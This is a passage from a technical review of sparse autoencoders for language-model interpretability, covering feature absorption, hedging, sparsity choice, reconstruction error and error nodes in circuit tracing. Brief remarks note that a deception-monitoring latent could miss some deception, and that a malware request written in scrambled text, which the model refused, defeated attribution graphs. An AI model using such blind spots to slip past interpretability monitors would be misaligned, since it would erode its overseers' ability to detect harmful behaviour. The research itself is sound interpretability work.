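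Imperfect latents can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check the result without them. Suppose a latent described as "surprise" fires on only 70% of surprising headlines. A researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and test whether the labels predict clicks, so the latent's errors don't affect the test. In detection or steering, the same errors would directly reduce performance.

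The argument holds for false leads, provided researchers check them on fresh data. The check cannot catch omissions, because a concept missing from the dictionary never becomes a hypothesis. Fidelity therefore still affects how much a researcher can discover.

Fidelity also matters more when the goal is to explain the model itself. Peng and colleagues' other main example is work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used related sparse models to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene on the model's activations to confirm this, because labelling text could not. An intervention on a feature is informative only if the feature resembles something the model uses.

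## How the pressure to be sparse distorts features

The dictionary that needs the fewest active latents isn't always the one that matches the model's concepts, even when the reconstruction is perfect.

### Two dictionaries with the same error

Suppose a model represents "animal" as a direction a and "dog" as a perpendicular direction d, both of length one. "Animal" is present on 20% of tokens. "Dog" is present on 5%, always together with "animal". The activation is then a on 15% of tokens, a + d on 5% and zero on the other 80%. Two different dictionaries reconstruct all of these tokens exactly:

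| Dictionary | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | a, on every animal | d, on dogs | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Absorbed | a, on animals other than dogs | a + d, on dogs | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |

Any penalty on the number of active latents favours the absorbed dictionary, even though its first latent does not fire on dogs. Someone looking at examples where that latent fires would see cats, horses and birds and label it "animal", but it would fail to fire on a quarter of the tokens that fit that label.

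An encoder can produce this pattern with one matrix multiplication. If latent 1's encoder direction is a − d, its score is 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs. An L1 penalty even provides a smooth path to it. Let latent 1's encoder direction be a − δd and latent 2's decoder direction be d + δa, so that δ = 0 gives the separate dictionary and δ = 1 the absorbed one. The reconstruction is exact for every δ in between. If the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, its average is λ times

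0.15 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.22 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

TopK designs have no sparsity penalty, but their fixed budget has the same effect. With a BatchTopK budget of 0.20 active latents per token, the absorbed dictionary still has no error. The separate dictionary has to drop 0.05 latents per token, which adds 0.05 to the squared error.

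Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A is for Absorption* by training a small L1 autoencoder on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two.

The table shows three distortions that researchers distinguish, as they would appear in this example.

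| | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Missing, because each kind of animal has its own latent | Includes the animal direction | Worse |
| Absorption | Fires on animals other than dogs | Includes the animal direction | Worse |
| Hedging | Fires on all animals, with some of the dog direction mixed in | Missing | Better |

### Splitting

If a dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every kind of animal, and each of these latents includes the animal direction, a general "animal" latent adds nothing to the reconstruction. One active latent per animal token is enough, so the sparsity pressure removes the general latent.

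Feature splitting is sometimes harmless. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and a user can treat them as a pair. Splitting does more harm when a concept breaks into dozens of pieces, especially if the model uses the general concept.

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues use sparse probes that predict a word's first letter from k latents. They score each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They count a letter as split if adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it.

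Measured splitting rates depend heavily on the settings, since splitting is more common at lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) found that BatchTopK autoencoders with 40 active latents on Gemma-2-2B used about three latents per letter. *C²R* (2026) reports an average of 1.12 for the same autoencoder design and language model, or 29 latents for 26 letters.

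Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that covers whole dictionaries rather than only first-letter concepts. When a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent is still there and mostly works. Chanin and colleagues describe a Gemma Scope latent that fires on words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires instead.

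The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe for S uses, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing it, the zeroing had almost no effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would normally be labelled "short".

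Their test repeats this analysis on many words. It selects words that the original probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fires, then zeroes the other latents to find the one with the largest effect. A word counts as absorbed if that latent points at least slightly along the probe direction and has a clearly larger effect than the runner-up. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

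This test probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already copied the spelling information to a later token. The *SAEBench* version avoids both problems by measuring contributions along the probe direction instead of zeroing latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports partial and full absorption separately, and adds families of concepts to the first-letter test.

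Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK with 40 active latents. *C²R* reports a rate of 0.20 for BatchTopK and found that absorption was no worse for rare letters than for common ones.

*C²R* adds a training term that makes the use of latents more consistent across samples. At moderate strength, the term cut the absorption rate to 0.06 without lowering a measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved. A stronger setting reached 0.04 but slightly lowered that measure. An existing alternative also reached 0.06, so the improvement over previous methods is modest.

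Absorption also happens outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Gaps like this matter most when someone uses a latent as a monitor. A latent for deception could look reliable in every example a person checks and still miss a particular kind of deception.

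Another 2026 paper uses the word "absorption" for something different. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k of them are active together, and each has a part of squared length α² that the shared direction doesn't capture. Coding each separately costs kλ. Using one shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα², so the shared latent is cheaper when

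λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With two active concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In all 30 synthetic-data settings tested, this formula predicted the point at which the lower-loss option changed, to within 15%. This collapse reduces fidelity to increase sparsity, whereas absorption in the animal example does not reduce fidelity.

### Hedging

Suppose the dictionary in the animal example has room for only one latent. If the latent points along a, it reconstructs other animals exactly and leaves out d on dogs, for a squared error of 0.05 per token. Tilting it towards d makes it worse on other animals but better on dogs. At an angle θ from a, the error is

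0.15 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest, at 0.035, when θ is about 17 degrees. The latent's direction is then 0.96a + 0.29d, so it no longer means just "animal". The latent still fires on the same 20% of tokens, so penalising the number of active latents wouldn't prevent the tilt.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed the same thing when they trained an autoencoder with one latent on a pair of features like these. Hedging requires only a correlation between two features, not a hierarchy. When the correlation is negative, the latent for one feature includes a negative component of the other. A strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features that also occur apart, because a latent that mixes them also fires on tokens where only the second feature occurs. The penalty doesn't prevent hedging when one feature always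 implies the other, or when the two are negatively correlated.

Hedging comes from the squared error rather than the sparsity penalty, so it persists in the designs that dropped L1. A narrower dictionary reduces splitting and absorption but increases hedging, so changing the dictionary's size can't remove all three.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continue training it and an unaltered copy on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The hedging degree is the average difference between each old latent's directions in the two autoencoders, measured along the new latents' directions, minus the amount expected for 64 random directions.

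In one case, a single latent added to a sparse autoencoder came to represent stylesheets in web pages. Of the existing latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction.

The hedging tests on Gemma-2-2B covered dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it didn't reach zero even in the widest dictionaries. The measure doesn't give the share of latents that are damaged, so it can't be compared with an absorption rate. It may also count some feature splitting as hedging, because a latent that narrows from "animals" to "cats" when a dog latent appears would shift in a similar way.

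### Allowing too few or too many active latents

Allowing too few active latents can cause the same mixing as having too few latents in the dictionary. Suppose two perpendicular features of length one each occur alone on 10% of tokens and together on another 10%. Representing them correctly takes an average of 0.4 active latents per token, but the autoencoder is limited to 0.3, which is enough for one on each token where either feature occurs. A correct dictionary must then drop a feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.10 per token. Tilting each latent's direction 22.5 degrees towards the other reduces the error to 0.059 but makes both latents mixtures, even though the dictionary has room for both features.

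Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on synthetic activations with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. The result for 18 agrees with the earlier finding in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that allowing too many active latents can lower the error while losing true features.

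At an L0 of 5, the incorrect dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features and restricted to the same L0, so a sparsity-fidelity curve would not reveal the problem. A training method that found exactly the right features would look worse than existing methods in this comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

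Mistakes made at low L0 are hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

One proposed indirect test for the right L0 in real language models is to average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the two-feature example, the cosine between the latents rises from 0 to 0.71. In the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the correct L0.

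On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, the average cosine similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200 in particular. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using this measure mainly to rule out bad values. Other tests support lower values. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the later ones, and Karvonen and colleagues suggested 50–150.

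A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents on Gemma-2-2B seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high. On synthetic data, its L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders change the training loss so that absorbing a general feature costs more. Training works as follows:

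1. The encoder computes one sparse code for the activation, as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first m₁ latents alone, then from the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group contains all the earlier ones.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions.

It therefore pays for the first latents to represent general features.

In the animal example, let the first group contain only latent 1. In the separate dictionary, latent 1 leaves out d on dogs, for an error of 0.05. In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 does not activate on dogs, so the group leaves out all of a + d, for an error of 0.10. Both full dictionaries still reconstruct the input exactly. If each group also adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, absorption lowers the total penalty by 0.10λ, so the separate dictionary is better whenever λ is below 0.5. Without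 the nested groups, the absorbed dictionary would be better for any positive λ.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with five groups of latents, ranging in size from 2,048 to the full 65,536. The table compares one of these autoencoders with a standard BatchTopK autoencoder, both with 40 active latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
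| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the spliced model's loss was similar for the two designs, so the lost variance may matter little to the model's predictions. Noise in the benchmark is unlikely to explain an absorption result this large.

The main disadvantage of Matryoshka training is hedging, because the first group acts as a very narrow autoencoder. In the animal example, tilting latent 1 about 9 degrees towards d reduces the summed error from 0.050 to 0.042. The "animal" latent then contains some of the dog direction, and the full dictionary no longer reconstructs other animals exactly. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

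Hedging adds some of the dog direction to the general latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it. To balance the two, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso give the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a synthetic example with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the two effects almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with equal weights, and absorption remained low. But one set of weights can't balance every parent and child, because the best weight depends on how often each occurs.

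*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic activations with 16,384 features, most of them arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka autoencoders came closest to the true feature directions and detected the features best, although they explained relatively little of the variance. Autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but they did this by using accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. The hierarchies in this data suit Matryoshka training, so its lead might be smaller on data with fewer of them.

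Even with Matryoshka training, useful features may not recur across runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

L0 treats every active latent as equally costly, whether the dictionary has a thousand entries or a billion. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message has to give its value, which takes B bits, and identify it among the D latents in the dictionary. The total per token is at most about

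L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7-bit values, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the autoencoder because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but the formula gives a description length of 2,006 bits, 1,999 of which identify the latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. With either figure, the code is longer than the ordinary one, so this dictionary is worse by description length even though it is ideal by L0.

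Widening the dictionary also increases the description length of each active latent. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 latents adds 2 bits per active latent, so the wider GPT-2 dictionary would need an L0 below about 59 to reduce the total description length.

If sender and receiver know how often each latent fires, they can use shorter messages for common events. A latent that is on with probability p then takes an average of

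H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to report as on or off. Take two independent features, "red" and "triangle", each present on 10% of tokens. Separate latents have an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third latent for red triangles, and using the other two only when one feature occurs without the other, lowers L0 to 0.19. But the code grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so description length favours the separate features. If the two features appeared together on 8% of tokens, the extra latent would shorten the code to 0.685 bits and be worth having.

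Description length doesn't automatically prevent absorption, as the animal example shows:

| Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" sent independently | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Absorbed | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| "Animal" first, then "dog" only if "animal" is on | 0.25 | 0.884 |

The absorbed dictionary still takes fewer bits if each latent is encoded independently. Separate features take fewer bits only if the code uses the fact that every dog is an animal, and the difference is then about 1%. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest autoencoders in which a specific latent, such as "dog", can fire only when its parent, such as "animal", does.

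One experiment compared the description lengths of autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with the same error. The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. People can see that strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but they have no similar way to check most of what a language model represents.

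The method also requires training many autoencoders that reach almost the same error. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that it therefore can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed dictionary size, because changing L0 also changes the error.

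## What a sparse code leaves out or represents badly

Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + e

The latents explain only the reconstruction x̂, not the error e. This omission matters because much of e is predictable, and it affects the model's output. Some of the information in x̂ is also represented in a form that is hard to read.

### What the error contains

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of GPT-4 autoencoders. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error floor of about 0.20, which is two-thirds of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents. They speculated that activations contain some dense structure, such as Gaussian noise, that a sparse code can't capture. However, the floor is extrapolated from the fitted curve, and Shi and colleagues note that its origin is unresolved.

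In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the reconstruction error of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the error e from the activation x on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A second regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Wider autoencoders tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

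A missing feature produces this predictable kind of error. Suppose the model represents a concept along a direction u that is perpendicular to every direction in the dictionary. The error then includes (u · x)u, which is a linear function of x, so the regression can recover it exactly. A threshold produces a different kind of error. If a latent reproduces a feature perfectly at strength 2 but stays off at strength 0.4, the error is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and no fixed multiple of the feature's strength gives both.

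Shrinkage does not fully account for the regression's predictions. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, and this error would also be linearly predictable, but predictions that corrected only for it would point in nearly the same direction as x. The actual predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x.

As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, the linearly predictable error shrank. The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. A wider dictionary therefore seems to help mainly by adding missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar pattern with autoencoders trained for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones did, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

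Nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, that a linear regression on the activation x can't predict. The regression can always predict x from itself, so whatever it misses in e is what it would miss in the autoencoder's output x̂, with the sign reversed. Nonlinear error therefore comes from the part of that output that isn't a linear function of x, and it doesn't have to correspond to anything nonlinear in the language model. Engels and colleagues suspect that it consists mostly of mistakes the autoencoder introduces.

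A test of this interpretation used artificial activations made from an autoencoder's reconstructions. The estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with noise added to these activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the autoencoder's output. The test failed when the activations were built from random directions, so the interpretation depends on real features being arranged much like the latents.

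A better encoder doesn't remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept a trained dictionary fixed and chose its active latents with gradient pursuit, a greedy search. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. The problem may lie in the dictionary or in the limit on active latents. This would fit Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that wrong directions in the dictionary did more harm than one-pass encoding.

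The linear and nonlinear parts of the error are fairly similar. Engels and colleagues took one Gemma autoencoder for which the two parts were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, and the latents for the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the increase in loss from splicing it into the model, roughly in proportion to that part's size. Engels and colleagues suggest giving autoencoders a low-rank dense path for directions that the latents don't learn.

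### Whether the errors do unusual damage

To test whether the error acts like random noise, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original. Each time, they measure the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. In early results for GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed the predictions much more than the random point did. This suggested that autoencoders systematically lose the information that matters most for the model's predictions.

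Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison with random directions. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a random error is equally likely to point in any direction. If GPT-2 small responded to only 50 of its 768 dimensions, a random error would have about 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an error made of missing features could have nearly all of it there. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions.

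Lee and Heimersheim moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with the same covariance. At the same distance from the original activation, these changes generally did about as much damage as the autoencoder's reconstruction. The match was close at layer 6 for autoencoders with a wide range of L0. It varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

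Reconstruction errors probably aren't unusually harmful compared with other changes made of things the model represents. But they still matter, because the model responds to them much more strongly than to random noise of the same size.

Damage can also depend on the error's direction, not only its size. For autoencoders trained end to end on the model's predictions, moving an activation along the error direction had little effect up to a distance of about 50, but the damage rose steeply beyond that. For comparison, two real activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average.

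### Latents that fire on much of the text

Even when the latents reproduce part of an activation, some of them may be dense, meaning that they fire on more than 10% of tokens. One view is that dense latents are artefacts of training, and some researchers add a penalty to the loss to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect dense signals in the model.

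Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. This makes sense if the model uses a single direction v to store a quantity that can be positive or negative. Latent activations can't be negative, so one latent has to add a multiple of v when the quantity is positive and another has to add a multiple of −v when it is negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two fires on almost every token.

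Sun and colleagues looked for paired latents by multiplying the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the latents in these pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions rather than being duplicates. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

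Sun and colleagues' main evidence comes from retraining. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new autoencoder trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Results were similar with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

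The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that each one corresponds to something the model uses. Delisle and Tan prove that even a single direction doesn't determine which latents will represent it. Suppose every activation is a multiple of v, and u is perpendicular to v. A dictionary could contain

d₁ = 0.17v + 0.98u

d₂ = 0.17v − 0.98u

With both latents at 2.88, the u parts cancel and the sum is v. Another dictionary could replace u with a different perpendicular direction and also reconstruct v exactly, yet no latent in one dictionary would have a cosine above about 0.03 with any latent in the other. Switching latents off could also be misleading. Switching off both leaves a squared error of 1, but switching off only d₁ leaves an error of about 8.3, because nothing then cancels the u part of d₂.

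Sun and colleagues found better evidence that the latents are meaningful by studying what they do. In JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, they identified six groups of dense latents with recognisable functions.

| Group | What the latents track or do | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
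| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is currently active in this text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate confidence | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Principal component | PC1 | Many layers |

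Some of these would be dense because every token has a position in its sentence, and a model needs that position to predict a full stop.

Nullspace latents are the clearest example of latents whose function can't be guessed from the tokens they fire on. Before a transformer turns its final activation into token scores, it rescales the activation to a standard size. Adding length in a direction that barely affects the scores therefore shrinks the rest of the activation and makes the model's predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if rescaling causes it. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, but removing some of the other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on certainty.

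The context-binding latents raise a problem for the idea of labelling latents. One pair from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and used a language model to judge which latent in the pair each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs on which steering worked best, the judgement was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases with example passages from the same text, and in 53–80% with examples from other texts. These latents may mark the current topic without having a fixed meaning, although a very abstract meaning that nobody has recognised is hard to rule out.

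More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when the latents represent real dense signals, they could span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses. The results are still good evidence against treating every dense latent as a training failure. A penalty that removes dense latents could move what they represent into the reconstruction error.

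### Concepts that don't fit on one direction

Some concepts need more than one direction. Days of the week form a cycle, and a model can represent them as points around a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved manifolds, here meaning smooth curves or surfaces on which a concept's values lie, for days, colours, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

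A sparse code can represent a circle in two ways. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active for any point. Or many latents can each cover a short arc, with only the nearest one active. The table gives the error for a circle centred on zero, with points spread evenly around it.

| Latents around the circle | Most active at once | FVU |
|---|---|---|
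| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.013 |

If the circle has radius one and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, sixteen latents give a lower total loss than three whenever λ is above about 0.013. The sparsity penalty can therefore split one concept across many latents. The reconstruction error also approaches zero as the number of latents grows, so a curved concept need not produce an error floor, as Shi and colleagues point out.

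Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. They call it shattering when different latents cover separate regions, and dilution when many overlapping latents are active and no small group can reconstruct the manifold. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, autoencoders came closest to capture with about four active latents, the number that matched the data. Shattering occurred with fewer active latents and dilution with more.

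They then trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and analysed those that explained at least 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that followed the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that followed the decade.

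Little of this information is missing from the reconstruction, so FVU doesn't reveal the problem. But someone who reads one latent at a time would see a detector for years ending in 7 and could easily miss that it is part of a representation of time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why dictionaries differ between training runs and why steering with single latents often works badly. Both explanations are plausible, since a circle can be divided into arcs in many ways and pushing an activation along one direction moves it off the circle. However, their experiments don't test either explanation directly.

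Bhalla and colleagues tried to find the pieces of a manifold without knowing the concept in advance. They fit a model of which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires. Grouping latents this way separated colours, days and temperatures, whereas grouping them by the angle between decoder directions did not. It also found a group that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

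### Error nodes in circuit analysis

Reconstruction error becomes more of a problem when researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model, a version with 10 million latents had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. It was tested on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. With every MLP replaced, the model's top next token matched the original's on only half of these prompts, because errors in early layers affect all later layers.

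To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues restore the exact error. They run the original model, record what the transcoder misses at each layer and token, and add it back as a constant:

MLP output = contributions of active latents + recorded error

Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. With the transcoder's recorded errors added back as constants, the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because a dictionary of random directions would match just as well, with a larger recorded error. The constants also stay the same when a researcher changes a latent, whereas in the original model the part the transcoder misses might change.

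The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

To see how much of an answer depends on errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

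A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through latents, rather than starting at an error node. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 60% from tokens and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so errors account for the other 52% of the influence. The completeness score is more lenient because it measures how much of the direct input to important nodes comes from non-error nodes. An explanation that traces the output only part of the way back to the tokens can therefore still raise it.

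Ameisen and colleagues compared the cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders on one example prompt, using the same total number of latents for both.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Influence from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

Longer paths probably explain why the replacement scores differ so much even though completeness is almost the same. If errors supplied 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path would keep 64% of its influence and a four-step path would keep 41%. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

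People usually read a pruned version of the graph, which leaves out more. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered completeness to 0.58. These scores count the removed nodes as errors.

Averages can also hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. This seriously limits the use of these graphs for studying jailbreaks, which often contain unusual text.

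Some of the error may be traceable to earlier components. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the sparse reconstructions of the components that feed into it. These explained up to about 10% of the error, which would give error nodes some inputs but leave most of their content unexplained.

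## Dense bypass paths beside an autoencoder's features

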